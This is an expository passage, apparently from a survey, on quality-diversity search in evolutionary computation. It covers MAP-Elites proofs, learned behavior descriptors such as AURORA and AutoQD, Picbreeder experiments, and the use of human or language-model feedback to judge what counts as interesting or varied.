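Mathematical proofs also show that keeping different kinds of candidates can help a quality-diversity search raise a stated objective. One of the clearest concerns problems like placing at most k sensors at n possible sites, where an extra sensor never reduces the total value but adds less when there are already many. *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization* analyzes MAP-Elites on such problems, with the number of chosen items (here, sensors) as the descriptor.

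The archive then holds the best selection found so far for each number of sensors. Adding the most useful extra sensor to the best selection of size i gives a good candidate for size i + 1. Because of the diminishing returns, this closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to the best possible value. After k such steps, the gap is at most

(1 − 1/k)ᵏ

of that value, which is always less than 1/e, or about 37 percent. MAP-Elites therefore reaches at least 63 percent of the best possible value, and its expected running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

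The paper compares this with an algorithm that uses the same population size and mutations but always discards the worst candidate overall. On some instances, that algorithm needs exponential time to reach even about half of the best possible value. The two algorithms differ only in which candidates compete, so the proof isolates the benefit of keeping selections of different sizes as stepping stones.

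Other proofs follow a similar pattern. *Runtime Analysis of Quality Diversity Algorithms* (Bossek and Sudholt, 2023) studies problems that include connecting a set of points with a network whose links have the lowest total weight. Its descriptor is the number of separate pieces in the network, so a low-weight network with three pieces can become a low-weight one with two. An earlier proof for the knapsack problem, which is to find the most valuable set of items within a weight limit, used what *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization* calls carefully designed behavior spaces. These let MAP-Elites imitate dynamic programming, a standard method that builds a solution from solutions to smaller problems. *Theoretical Analysis of Quality Diversity Algorithms for a Classical Path Planning Problem* (2024) proves that MAP-Elites can efficiently find the shortest paths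 between all pairs of points, a problem that already requires many solutions and so has a natural behavior space.

In these proofs, the descriptor divides the problem so that a solution to one part helps with the next. Finding such a division takes insight into the problem, but the descriptor does not contain the solution, because the number of sensors does not indicate which sites are good. The proofs also apply only to objectives that someone can write down, not to searches for interesting or useful things that nobody can define.

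### What must a formal statement contain?

Calling a search "open" or "without an objective" leaves out most of what another researcher would need to repeat it. A complete statement has to include at least four things:

| Part | What it must state | In the hard maze | What human purposes determine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptor | What the program records about a candidate | Final x and y position | Which differences count |
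| Distance | How far apart two descriptors are | Squared straight-line distance | How much each difference counts |
| Bounds | Which behaviors belong to the space | The outer walls | Which possible behaviors to ignore, if any |
| Criterion | What a candidate must achieve to survive or to count as a success | Finishing within five units of the goal | What is acceptable or successful |

In the hard maze, only the stopping criterion uses the goal's location. A minimal criterion has more influence because it also affects which candidates can reproduce.

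Quality-diversity methods also need a fitness function. *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* (2026) uses a version of MAP-Elites that prioritizes successful candidates. According to the paper, the hardest part of designing such a search is finding a success condition, fitness function and descriptor that together produce a large, varied archive, and this normally takes an expert.

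Doncieux and colleagues point out that a candidate's descriptor can also change with the starting position, the length of the run and the environment, so a full statement has to specify these too. A robot that is in a corridor when its run ends at 400 time steps might have reached the next room by 2,000.

Bounds can come from nature or from the designer. A robot's joints limit how it can move, which reflects no purpose beyond the choice of robot, but a rule that ignores every robot outside a certain area does reflect a purpose. Leaving the bounds out doesn't make the search neutral either, because novelty search gets lost in unrestricted domains, as *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) notes.

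MAP-Elites needs bounds on the descriptor space to draw its grid. *Vector Quantized-Elites* (2025) calls dividing this space into cells the algorithm's main challenge, especially when the space has no well-defined limits. *Dominated Novelty Search* adds that a grid works poorly when the reachable behaviors form a complicated shape or separate regions. Choosing the cell size is another judgment about which differences are worth keeping.

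The number of neighbors, the archive rule and the mutation method also belong in the statement. Experimenters usually choose them for technical reasons, but they can still favor some behaviors over others. On the spiral, encoding candidates by angle was enough to push the search outward, although nobody had any reason to prefer the outside.

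## Can the behavior space be learned from data?

Researchers have looked for ways to have a program learn the descriptor, so that less depends on a person's judgment of which differences matter. The earliest methods still need considerable input from the designer, but later ones need less.

### Features derived from the task

*Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics* derives the descriptor from a formal description of the task. The experimenter lists the groups of things in the environment, such as robots, a gate and walls, and the values that can change, such as a robot's speed. The program then computes the same kinds of features for every task: the size of each group, its average state, how spread out its members are, and how far it is from the other groups. It records the average and final value of each feature and adds the length of the run, so ten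 features give a descriptor of 21 numbers.

This was tested on three simulated tasks in which robots had to escape through a gate that closes soon after the first one passes, share a single charging station, or catch fleeing prey. Every version of novelty search, combined here with selection for fitness, beat selection for fitness alone. The hand-made descriptors, with only four numbers each, performed slightly but significantly better than the others in the first two tasks.

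In the gate task, the derived feature most closely related to fitness was whether the gate was closing at the end of the run. The hand-made descriptor did not include this feature, but the program could find it only because the experimenters had listed the closing of the gate among the values that can change.

An optional step gives more weight to features that carry more information about the fitness score, which makes the descriptor depend on the objective again. This weighting improved fitness significantly only in the charging task, where the unweighted version explored most evenly and reached a region the others had left largely unexplored.

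Another approach is to learn a descriptor from experience with similar tasks, as Meyerson, Lehman and Miikkulainen did with related mazes in *Learning Behavior Characterizations for Novelty Search* (2016). Researchers don't have to name the important features, but they still have to choose the family of tasks, and success in those tasks determines which differences in behavior the descriptor captures. It may therefore encode more information about the goal than a simple hand-made descriptor, such as final position.

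### Comparing recordings by compression

Faustino Gomez avoided features altogether in *Sustaining Diversity Using Behavioral Information Distance* (2009), by comparing records of what agents did. One of the proposed measures is the normalized compression distance. If C(x) is the length of recording x after compression, and xy is the two recordings joined together, then

d(x, y) = [C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y)).

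Suppose two recordings compress to 100 and 120 bytes. If they compress to 130 bytes together, they have a lot in common, and the distance is 30/120 = 0.25. If they need 210 bytes together, the distance is 110/120, or about 0.92.

The ideal version of this distance replaces C with the length of the shortest program that produces the recording. This version is called universal because it can capture any regularity that a computer could use. No algorithm can calculate that length in general, so in practice the result depends on the compressor. A typical file compressor detects repeated sequences but may not detect that one robot's commands are another's with left and right swapped.

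The distance also depends on what the experimenter records. If the recording contains only motor commands, a robot that drives across a room and one that pushes against a wall can look almost identical. *Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics* adds that generic measures based on sensors and motors are very hard for people to interpret.

### How AURORA learns a descriptor

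AURORA, a quality-diversity algorithm for robots, learns to compress its recordings while the search is running. Grillotti and Cully (2021), in *Unsupervised Behaviour Discovery with Quality-Diversity Optimisation*, describe the following loop:

1. The program picks candidates from its collection, copies and mutates them, and runs the copies.
2. It records each copy's fitness and raw sensor data, such as a camera picture or the full path of an object.
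3. An encoder compresses the sensor data into a few numbers, which become the descriptor.
4. The program stores candidates that are novel or fit enough.
5. At intervals, it trains the encoder on the sensor data of all stored candidates and recalculates their descriptors.

The algorithm retrains the encoder often at first, when most behaviors are new, and less often later. If the first training comes at iteration 10, the next ones come at 30, 60, 100 and 150.

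The encoder can be the first half of an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks trained together. The encoder E turns the data x into a short code, and the decoder D tries to rebuild the data from the code. Training typically reduces the squared error

‖x − D(E(x))‖².

The code therefore has to keep the information that helps most in rebuilding the data. Using the raw data as the descriptor would take a lot of computation, and comparing two pictures pixel by pixel is often a poor measure of how similar they are.

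Each time a learned descriptor is retrained, the space of codes can stretch or shrink, so a distance that was large before retraining may be small afterward. AURORA therefore adjusts the minimum distance between stored candidates during the search.

In three simulated robotic tasks, AURORA performed about as well as methods with hand-made descriptors and found behaviors that were novel in more respects. Grillotti and Cully explain the second result with a robot that pushes an object. A descriptor that records only the object's final position would treat different routes to that position as the same behavior, but an encoder that receives the whole path can distinguish them.

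### TAXONS and STAX

TAXONS uses an autoencoder too, but for novelty search. It selects candidates for surprise as well as novelty. Surprise is the autoencoder's error in reconstructing a candidate's data, and a large error suggests that the autoencoder was trained on little similar data. This is a reasonable sign of novelty as long as the data are predictable. If a camera picks up random flicker, the error can stay high however often the robot repeats the same behavior.

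*Discovering and Exploiting Sparse Rewards in a Learned Behavior Space* introduces STAX, which extends TAXONS to make use of rewards. STAX alternates between two phases. In the first, it explores as TAXONS does, but treats novelty and surprise as two objectives instead of selecting by one or the other. In the second, it starts a local search around any candidate that has earned a reward. It keeps one archive of varied candidates and another of rewarded ones. In three environments with rare rewards, STAX performed comparably to existing methods that needed more prior information about the task.

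Since the phases are separate, the reward doesn't directly determine which candidates count as new. It can still affect this indirectly, because the program also trains the autoencoder on data from the rewarded candidates.

### AutoQD

An encoder that is good at rebuilding sensor data doesn't necessarily capture how a robot behaves. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025), in *AutoQD*, start instead from the policy, the rule by which a robot chooses an action in each state. They describe a policy by its occupancy measure, which gives the share of time it spends on each combination of a state s and an action a:

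ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) · [P₀(s, a) + γP₁(s, a) + γ²P₂(s, a) + …].

Here Pₜ(s, a) is the probability that the robot is in state s and takes action a at time t. The discount γ gives earlier moments more weight. With the paper's value of 0.999, the first step of a 1,000-step run counts about 2.7 times as much as the last. Under standard assumptions, including that the policy has access to the full state, every policy has its own occupancy measure.

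The program cannot use this distribution directly as a descriptor, so it compresses it:

1. It runs each policy five times and turns every state-action pair into 100 numbers, using cosines of randomly weighted sums. The discounted average of these numbers represents the policy.
2. It applies principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most, to the policies in the archive. It keeps four directions, and fitter policies have more influence on them.
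3. It scales each direction and divides it into 10 intervals, which makes 10,000 cells. CMA-MAE, the algorithm with slowly rising thresholds described earlier, then searches for the best policy in each cell.

The program repeats the second step five times during a run of 500 iterations.

Hedayatian and Nikolaidis prove that distances between the lists of 100 numbers approximate an established distance between occupancy measures, and that the approximation improves with more runs and more cosines. The proof doesn't cover the reduction to four directions or show whether the distance suits a user's purpose. The distance depends on a setting called the kernel width. For a robot with 23 state and action values, their rule sets the width to about 4.8, which gives two state-action pairs one unit apart a similarity of 0.98 out of 1. With a width of 1, it would be 0.61.

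AutoQD was tested on six simulated robots, with three runs each. The baselines included the same search with hand-made descriptors, mostly based on foot contact, and a version of AURORA that encodes an episode's last state. The measures included the QD-score, computed on cells defined by the hand-made descriptors, and the Vendi score, which estimates how many effectively different policies a collection contains. Ten policies would have a Vendi score of 2 if they formed two groups of five identical policies, with nothing in common between the groups.

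| Robot | QD-score, in units of 10,000 (AutoQD / hand-made / AURORA) | Vendi score (AutoQD / hand-made / AURORA) |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 361.4 / 182.6 / 5.6 | 72.4 / 39.5 / 1.1 |
| HalfCheetah | 30.8 / 24.9 / 11.4 | 5.3 / 3.4 / 5.8 |
| Hopper | 1.8 / 1.2 / 1.1 | 4.5 / 2.9 / 2.7 |
| Swimmer | 21.3 / 11.1 / 8.1 | 16.9 / 4.7 / 6.8 |
| Walker2d | 18.4 / 11.4 / 7.7 | 8.4 / 10.2 / 2.5 |
| BipedalWalker | 6.1 / 1.8 / 3.0 | 12.2 / 1.6 / 2.9 |

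The QD-scores are stronger evidence for AutoQD than the Vendi score, because they count cells that the hand-made search was designed to fill and AutoQD was not. The Vendi score is less independent because it compares policies by the same kind of state-action features as AutoQD, although with a separate random set.

On Walker2d, hand-made descriptors gave the most variety and the highest quality-weighted Vendi score (9.1, against 7.2 for AutoQD). The difference in variety could be chance, since there were three runs and AutoQD's Vendi score had a standard error of 3.2. But when Hedayatian and Nikolaidis looked at the robots, they saw that AutoQD concentrated on different movements of the lowest joints on Walker2d and neglected gaits that lift the whole leg. On HalfCheetah, it collected many ways of sliding slowly along the ground. They suspect that stable movements are easy to find early on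 and then dominate the four directions, so the search keeps collecting variations of them.

The table also shows that AURORA had a lower QD-score than the hand-made descriptors on five of the six robots. This doesn't directly contradict Grillotti and Cully's results, because the tasks were different and AURORA had to use a fixed grid instead of its own flexible archive. A version of AURORA that encoded the sequence of states instead of just the last one did better than the hand-made descriptors on three robots.

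The search method can matter as much as the descriptor. PGA-ME, which uses gradients, was run with hand-made descriptors. It filled more of the hand-made cells than AutoQD on three of the six robots and found a better single policy on five of the six.

In one test that didn't depend on any descriptor, Hedayatian and Nikolaidis changed the friction or the mass of BipedalWalker and measured how well the best policy in each collection performed. Over the range of friction values, AutoQD's total was 1,430, compared with 1,309 for AURORA and 30 for the hand-made descriptors. The policies found with hand-made descriptors could hardly walk even before the change, so AutoQD's small lead over AURORA is more informative than its lead over them.

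### Learning the search space instead

The behavioral foundation models of Bendib and colleagues, described earlier, learn a search space from recordings of movement. The recordings determine which behaviors the search can easily produce, but a person still designs the descriptors that determine which behaviors count as different. These descriptors are foot contact for walking robots, position in the maze, and the angle and width of a robotic arm's grip.

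The choice of recordings therefore matters. In a maze for a four-legged robot, Bendib and colleagues mixed recordings of random exploration with recordings of expert movement. Results got steadily worse as the share of expert data increased, because experts take only a few efficient paths. Recordings from a single corner of the maze also reduced performance, but the search still clearly beat CMA-ME.

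A quality-diversity search can be a poor source of varied recordings. On a walking robot, the QD-score was 16,471 with recordings from an exploration method but 5,654 with recordings from a quality-diversity search. The exploration method looks for states that a network predicts badly, regardless of which descriptor is used later. The quality-diversity search had spent much of its time refining candidates close to its existing elites.

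The training loss, the error that training reduces, also makes a large difference. Bendib and colleagues compared models trained with different losses, using the same search algorithm. In the maze, with position as the descriptor and low energy use as the goal, the QD-score was 3,657 with a model that learns how often each state leads to later states and 274 with one trained mainly to give successive states similar codes.

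The network stays fixed during the search, so the search cannot find behaviors that the network cannot produce. AURORA and AutoQD avoid this limit by searching over the policies' own parameters, but they don't have the recordings to help when rewards are rare.

### Using a network trained on other data

A program can also use a network trained for another purpose. Grillotti and Cully describe an early example, Innovation Engines, which used an image classifier's labels as descriptors, so an image was new if the classifier assigned it to a new category. *Exploring Definitions of Quality and Diversity in Sonic Measurement Spaces* points out that this favors what the classifier can recognize and may miss new kinds of things that fit none of its categories.

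ASAL, a 2024 system that searches for artificial-life simulations, replaces the labels with embeddings, which are lists of numbers produced by a model trained on captioned images. Two simulations count as different if their pictures have distant embeddings. This removes the fixed list of categories and probably matches human ideas of difference better than comparing pixels does. But the model learned from pictures that people chose to publish and describe, so it may be poor at separating patterns that nobody has had a reason to caption.

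### What does a person still choose?

| Method | What the program works out | What a person still chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Features derived from the task | The values of standard features | The things and values to list, the types of feature, the distance between things |
| Compression distance | How much two recordings share | What to record, the compressor |
| AURORA, TAXONS and STAX | A short code for the sensor data | The sensors, when to record, the encoder and its loss, the number of dimensions |
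| AutoQD | The directions in which policies vary most | The state variables, the discount, the kernel width, the number of dimensions, the weight of fitness |
| Behavioral foundation models | A space of behaviors to search | The recordings, the loss, the length of the code, the whole descriptor |
| ASAL | Distances between pictures of simulations | The pretrained model and so its training data, the distance, what to picture and when |

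Even the choice of sensors can determine which behaviors count as different. Suppose a robot has one sensor for its position and ten thermometers that always give the same reading, and the program scales all eleven readings to have a variance of 1. If position and temperature are unrelated, the thermometers contribute a variance of 10 along a single direction, while position contributes 1. A one-dimensional descriptor from PCA would record temperature and ignore where the robot went, only because the robot has more thermometers than position sensors.

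Most of these choices encode less about the goal than a hand-made descriptor does. Fitness is an exception, because AutoQD deliberately uses it to shape the descriptor, although removing this influence made no significant difference in a test with eight runs on Walker2d. Most of the choices are also harder to understand than a hand-made descriptor. Someone who picks final position knows that the search will ignore routes, but hardly anyone could predict which gaits a kernel width of 4.8 will treat as alike.

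### Variation that nobody asked for

The main objection to learned descriptors is that the largest variation in the data may not interest anyone. *Exploring Definitions of Quality and Diversity in Sonic Measurement Spaces* partly tests this by using MAP-Elites to search for synthetic sounds. For each sound, 96 numbers described the shape of its spectrum and how it changed over time. PCA or an autoencoder reduced these to two dimensions, which formed a 100 by 100 grid. For comparison, a hand-made grid used two standard audio features, spectral slope and spectral rolloff, which describe how a sound's energy is distributed over low and high frequencies. Fitness was similarity to one reference sound, and each setup had five runs of 300,000 evaluations.

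| Descriptor | Diversity | Coverage | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA, trained once | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| PCA, retrained during the search | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Autoencoder, trained once | 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Autoencoder, retrained during the search | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Hand-made | 0.15 | 0.89 | 0.66 |

PCA scored more than three times as high as the hand-made descriptor on diversity, the average distance between the features of the stored sounds. The hand-made descriptor had the best coverage and fitness, though coverage was measured on a different grid in each case. The researchers noticed that the sounds from the hand-made grid were noisy despite their high fitness.

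The comparison favors PCA because diversity appears to be measured as distance in the same 96 features that PCA compresses, so a descriptor that spreads sounds out along those features should score well. A fairer check placed the sounds from the learned spaces on the hand-made grid. They reached most of its areas but covered less of it than the direct search had. Searches using the learned descriptors therefore found only part of the variety an expert would have asked for.

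The researchers value retraining because it keeps sounds competing with each other. With PCA, however, retraining did not increase final diversity, and coverage and fitness were lower. One likely reason is that each retraining moves the stored sounds around the grid, so some that had separate cells end up competing for the same one.

The fitness function also affected variety. With the same type of descriptor, diversity rose from 0.51 to 0.80 when the fitness function compared each sound with its 15 nearest neighbors in a large collection of reference sounds instead of with a single reference. A single reference rewards the sounds in every cell for resembling the same sound, which reduces the variety the descriptor is meant to produce.

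The researchers also chose in advance to remove the feature that mostly represents a sound's overall energy, so that the search would focus on timbre instead of loudness. This suits music, but a search for alarm signals might need the opposite choice, and PCA could not have made that choice from the recordings alone. Some researchers therefore train descriptors on human judgments of which things are alike.

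## Can people or language models judge what is interesting?

The most direct way to use human judgment is to let people do the selecting. Picbreeder, a picture-breeding website, did this from 2008 until about 2016. Visitors saw 15 images and picked one or more, which the program mutated or crossed to produce the next 15. They could publish pictures they liked, and others could continue breeding from them. *Novelty-assisted Interactive Evolution Of Control Behaviors* (Woolley, 2012) reports that the site had more than 8,000 published images by May 2012. Nobody had to define what made a picture worth keeping, and each visitor could select for different qualities.

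A small neural network called a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN) draws each picture. It takes a pixel's position and distance from the center and returns the pixel's brightness or color. The first networks have one hidden node and five connections, and NEAT, the algorithm from the maze experiments, gradually adds more of both. The nodes compute functions such as sine waves and bell curves. A bell curve has the same value at x and −x, so a network that uses one early on tends to draw symmetric pictures.

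Most possible CPPNs draw meaningless blobs, yet visitors bred a skull in 74 generations, a butterfly in 90 and a car in 106, counted from the start of each picture's lineage. The skull's ancestors looked like a crescent, a donut and a dish, and the visitors who chose them were not trying to make a skull.

### The same pictures as targets

Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tested whether the same algorithm could find such pictures again when they were the objective. They chose six images from Picbreeder and wrote a fitness function that compared each candidate with the target by the brightness of each pixel and the change in brightness between neighboring pixels. They kept Picbreeder's software and settings where they could, but used a population of 150 instead of 15. They ran the algorithm 20 times for each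 target, for up to 30,000 generations per run, and counted a run as successful if its fitness exceeded 0.75 out of 1.

| Target | Successful runs | Generations (objective search / Picbreeder) | Connections (objective search / Picbreeder) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 14 of 20 | 3,774 / 1 | 23.4 / 5 |
| Crescent | 11 of 20 | 3,500 / 12 | 26.4 / 7 |
| Eye | 1 of 20 | 4,840 / 12 | 24 / 16 |
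| Warp | 0 of 20 | – / 5 | – / 12 |
| Butterfly | 0 of 20 | – / 90 | – / 75 |
| Skull | 0 of 20 | – / 74 | – / 57 |

The numbers for objective search are averages over the successful runs. The fitness function worked when Woolley and Stanley supplied the right network structure for the simple pattern. The search then only had to find five weights, and 19 of 20 runs succeeded.

They blame deception, and argue that a more accurate measure of resemblance would make the problem worse because it would penalize even more heavily the eye's early ancestors, which looked nothing like an eye. They explain the oversized networks similarly. The search rewards any small change that makes part of the picture look more like the target, and each such change adds some structure, so the finished network is a patchwork.

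A failed run evaluated 4.5 million pictures, while the line that led to the skull involved about 1,110. But this comparison makes Picbreeder look more efficient than it was, because the 1,110 leave out all the lines that led elsewhere. The skull was one of thousands of published pictures, and nobody had chosen it as a target in advance. Woolley and Stanley say that even a person would find it virtually impossible to breed the skull again from scratch. Their experiment therefore shows that a particular picture is very hard to reach by selecting for resemblance to it, but not that people reach a given target sooner, because no group of people was given one.

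Some of the failure also comes from the search method. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) cites later work in which quality-diversity search helped with Picbreeder targets. Gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts all of a network's weights to reduce the error, works well if someone fixes the network's structure beforehand.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

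Since gradient descent can reproduce the Picbreeder skull, researchers can compare two networks with the same output. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar, Clune and colleagues converted the original skull network into a layered network that performs the same computation. They then gave a copy random weights and trained it to draw the skull, producing a picture that looks identical to the original.

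Each hidden neuron of a CPPN also has a value at every pixel, so the researchers could display it as an image. In the Picbreeder network, symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and different neurons correspond to the outline, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. The two halves of the trained network's image do not become symmetric until the output layer. When the researchers varied one weight at a time in the Picbreeder network, one weight changed the height of the mouth and another made the skull wink, whereas such changes distorted the picture in the trained network. Kumar and colleagues call the Picbreeder network's organization a unified factored representation and the trained network's a fractured entangled representation. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) describes the same contrast for the butterfly.

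Kumar and colleagues think the order of discovery matters. The skull's ancestors were symmetric long before they looked like a skull, and a face with eyes and a mouth also appeared before the skull did, so later pictures inherited these features. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) adds that Picbreeder favors networks whose mutations produce varied pictures that people find compelling, whereas gradient descent only rewards a closer match to the target picture. A visitor sees the mutated offspring before choosing, so a network with appealing offspring is more likely to have descendants.

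However, the comparison changes several things at once. Visitors' choices replaced a fixed target, and NEAT grew its networks gradually, while gradient descent started with a full-sized one. Kumar and colleagues say they don't know how much NEAT contributed. They suspect the objective matters more, since NEAT also produced bloated networks when Woolley and Stanley gave it targets. They suggest that large language models may have fractured representations too, but the evidence is indirect.

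In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) found that the wiring explains part of the difference. They kept the connections of a Picbreeder network, reset its trainable weights to random values and retrained it with gradient descent. The resulting neurons were partly organized and often symmetric. They also trained densely connected networks and removed neurons that duplicated others, which cut one network from 5,477 weights to 343 and made its features clearer. To measure the effect, they changed each weight in turn and used a vision-language model to judge whether the picture still showed the same object. On this test, three standard ways of removing weights scored zero, while their own method scored above zero.

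The networks also needed the right number of layers, which varied by picture. Even then, gradient descent never matched the organization of the Picbreeder originals. But training toward a target can recover some of that organization, so the lack of an objective can't be the whole explanation.

### People who steer a novelty search

People get tired of selecting candidates, often after 10 to 20 generations. In *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution*, Woolley and Stanley therefore automate most of the exploration with novelty search. A user looks at the paths of a dozen robots in a maze and picks the promising robots. The user then asks for ordinary offspring, a short novelty search that starts from the chosen robots, or optimization toward the goal.

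Six people who knew evolutionary algorithms each solved the hard maze five times. They needed 7,481 evaluations on average, compared with 33,320 for novelty search alone. On average, a run took 32 human choices and less than seven minutes. The participants asked for a novelty search in 59 percent of their choices and for optimization in 12 percent.

Being able to see the way through the maze does not by itself explain the users' advantage. The researchers tested this with a search whose fitness function rewarded each waypoint along the correct route, and it needed 26,954 evaluations. Woolley and Stanley think people also notice details that are hard to put into a formula, such as whether a robot makes unnecessary loops. But their users knew they had to solve the maze, and could start again when they felt stuck. They supplied a goal as well as a sense of what looked promising, which is different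 from choosing pictures on Picbreeder.

### Asking which two are more alike

Nobody could look through the 40 million gaits that MAP-Elites evaluated for the six-legged robot. Some researchers instead ask people a limited number of questions and train a descriptor on the answers. In *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), or QDHF, people see three items, a, b and c, and choose whether b or c is more like a.

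A model z turns each item into a few numbers, which serve as its descriptor. If the answer is b, training reduces the triplet loss

max(0, m + ‖z(a) − z(b)‖ − ‖z(a) − z(c)‖),

where the double bars give the distance between two descriptors. The loss reaches zero once c is farther from a than b is, by at least the margin m. Suppose m is 1, b is 3 units from a, and c is 2 units from a. The loss is then 1 + 3 − 2 = 2, and training moves b closer to a and c farther away. If the distances become 1 and 4, the loss is zero and this answer no longer changes the model. A quality-diversity search then uses z like any other descriptor, and QDHF can collect more answers as the search finds new kinds of items.

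On a simulated robotic arm and a maze task, QDHF did better than methods that learn descriptors without human input and about as well as hand-made descriptors. In those tests, though, a program answered the comparison questions by consulting the hand-made descriptor. The tests show that comparisons can recover an existing descriptor, but not that people would answer consistently enough for QDHF to learn one that nobody has in mind. For pictures from a text-to-image model, QDHF used data on which images people find alike. It produced more varied pictures, and participants in a user study preferred its results.

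*Diversity from Human Feedback* (DivHF; Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2023) learns a descriptor from human feedback about similarity and combines it with MAP-Elites. On simulated robots, its descriptors matched human preferences much better than descriptors learned from data alone.

Both methods move the choice of descriptor from the designer to the people who answer. The question still leaves open which kind of similarity matters. If people are asked whether a red apple is more like a green apple or a red ball, someone who thinks of fruit will choose the green apple, and someone who thinks of color will choose the ball. A single model trained on both people's answers will be a compromise that may match neither person's idea of variety. The designer also chooses which items to show and whom to ask.

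### Language models in the judge's place

Language models can answer far more questions than people can. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (Bradley, Dai and colleagues, 2023), or QDAIF, applies MAP-Elites to creative writing and uses a language model to rate each text's quality and classify its kind. For a short story, the model might judge whether it is well written, which determines its fitness, and whether the ending is happy or sad, which determines its cell. QDAIF filled more of the chosen space with good texts than control methods without quality-diversity search, and human ratings agreed reasonably well with the model's. But a person still chose the dimensions, and the method doesn't test whether a reader would care more about the ending or the style.

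OMNI (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to choose what a learning agent should practice. An earlier approach avoids tasks that are too easy or too hard by selecting those on which the agent is making progress. However, an agent can make progress on endless trivial variations of a task. OMNI therefore also prompts a language model with a list of tasks the agent already does well, to identify which others would be interesting. The agent then practices mostly tasks that are both learnable and interesting. In simulated game worlds, agents trained this way learned more than agents that practiced random tasks or tasks selected only by learning progress.

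The result is somewhat less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers had added many dull tasks themselves, such as collecting larger amounts of a material. OMNI showed that a language model can recognize this kind of repetition. Recognizing which of several unfamiliar tasks will lead to further progress is harder.

OMNI-EPIC (Faldor, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) removes the fixed list of tasks. A language model describes a new task, then writes code to simulate a world for it and to check whether the task has been completed. A language model also compares the task with similar earlier ones and rejects it if it adds nothing interesting. Versions without the archive of earlier tasks or without this comparison produced less varied tasks.

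### Descriptors written by a language model

The robotics system in *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* starts with a task described in ordinary language, such as grasping a mug. The language model GPT-4o writes one success test and three fitness functions. It also proposes four moments in a movement and four quantities to measure at those moments, which combine into 16 descriptors, each with its own grid. For the mug, one descriptor was the gripper's position at first contact. The system briefly tries each fitness function, then continues with the one that found the most successful movements.

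The researchers compared this method with three others, each given the same number of evaluations. One used a single set of functions from GPT-4o, without exploring alternatives. Another used functions written by experts, and the third was a genetic algorithm with no measure of diversity. The table shows how many cells of the experts' grid each method filled with successful movements, averaged over five runs.

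| Task | 16 descriptors from GPT-4o | One set from GPT-4o | Experts' functions | Genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp a mug | 375.5 | 140.5 | 5.8 | 0 |
| Open a drawer | 334.4 | 97.0 | 113.2 | 0.6 |
| Turn on a tap | 85.0 | 85.0 | 85.0 | 84.6 |
| Slide a mug | 140.6 | 137.6 | 109.8 | 8.6 |

The new method did best on the two harder tasks, although its grasping results varied widely (standard deviation 180.5). These results don't show that GPT-4o chooses better descriptors than experts, because the experts' version had one grid, the new method had 16, and no version used several expert descriptors. With only one set of functions, GPT-4o did better than the experts at grasping and slightly worse at opening the drawer.

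The experts had chosen descriptors that distinguish useful ways of doing a task. The researchers say the categories these define fill slowly at first because few movements qualify, but they expect the experts' version to overtake the language model's in longer runs. People also decided what the program could measure and limited the robot to closing its gripper and then moving in a straight line, so the language model could only choose among differences that those decisions allowed.

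### Replacing Picbreeder's visitors

Earle and colleagues tested a more open-ended kind of judgment by rebuilding Picbreeder with vision-language models in place of human users. In each session, a model started from either random pictures or an image it chose from a sample of the archive. With no target and little guidance, it selected parents for 20 generations and then published one picture. The researchers did six runs of 2,000 sessions with each setup, mostly using Gemini 2.5 Pro, and compared the results with the original human archive.

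They measured how well each archive depicted 1,824 common objects, how far its pictures were spread out according to an image model, and how far apart descriptions of the pictures were in meaning. Higher numbers are better:

| Who selects | Common objects | Visual variety | Variety of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 |
| One model | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 |
| One model with 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 |
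| Random choice | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 |

The single model made more recognizable pictures than random choice, but its archive was hardly more varied. It often published dozens of small variations of the same image, such as a fox or a fishbone, and returned to the same parent images more often than people did. It kept starting from favorites in the archive even when Earle and colleagues replaced all its selections within a session with random ones. People also made larger leaps between images. One human lineage went from a face to an eye, then to a frog and then to a car, while a model reached a car through a car seat, a dashboard and a hood ornament.

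A model given only the current pictures often published duplicates. Including one previous step improved every measure of quality and variety, but a longer memory did not reliably help. With ten previous steps, several runs filled up with nearly photographic soda cans.

Giving the model many personalities increased variety, but 10 to 20 percent of the resulting archives were noisy patterns people could not interpret. Gemini 2.5 Pro also wrote the descriptions the researchers used to measure meaning, so a pattern that prompted odd descriptions could count as new. The score of 0.734 is therefore weak evidence that the model's archive was as varied as the human one. The newer Gemini 3 Pro did worse than 2.5 in the same test, so a generally more capable model may not be a better visitor.

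### Which theorems do mathematicians single out?

Mathematics offers a way to test such judgments on a large scale. Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, notes that exploring agents often use a language model to judge what is interesting, without comparing its judgments with what people select. Other programs calculate interestingness from their own learning, for example from their progress in compressing what they have seen. Gangloff instead looked at Mathlib, a library of computer-checked mathematics whose contributors list the main results of each file.

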